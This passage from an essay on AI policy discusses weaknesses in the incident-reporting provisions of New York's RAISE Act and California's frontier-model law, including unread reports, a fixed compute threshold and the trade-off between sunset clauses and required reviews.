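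A lower threshold could create a different problem, because officials may not read the reports they receive. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act on reporting duties, requires the state to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public. California's law makes the same distinction, although Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites the public to use its confidential reporting portal. An ignored warning can be worse than none, since the person who sent it may assume that someone is dealing with it. The remedy is to fund staff to read the reports, as well as the forms used to collect them, and to require officials to disclose what they did with the reports. New York's yearly summary must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, but it need not include the number of reports that led to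 an investigation.

Rules can also stay in force after the reason for them has gone. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the laws won't cover dangerous new models but will still cover older, weaker ones that needed more. Opponents of regulation can fairly point out that agencies seldom volunteer to give up a duty, and that filling in useless forms leaves companies less time for safety work.

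An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a rule. But if the public has lost interest by then, a useful rule may lapse because nobody campaigns to renew it, or an industry that opposes it may only need to wait. Requiring a review, but keeping the rule in force unless legislators repeal it, would preserve some pointless paperwork. For AI that is usually the smaller problem, because officials can abolish an unnecessary form later but can't recover years of incident records that nobody kept.
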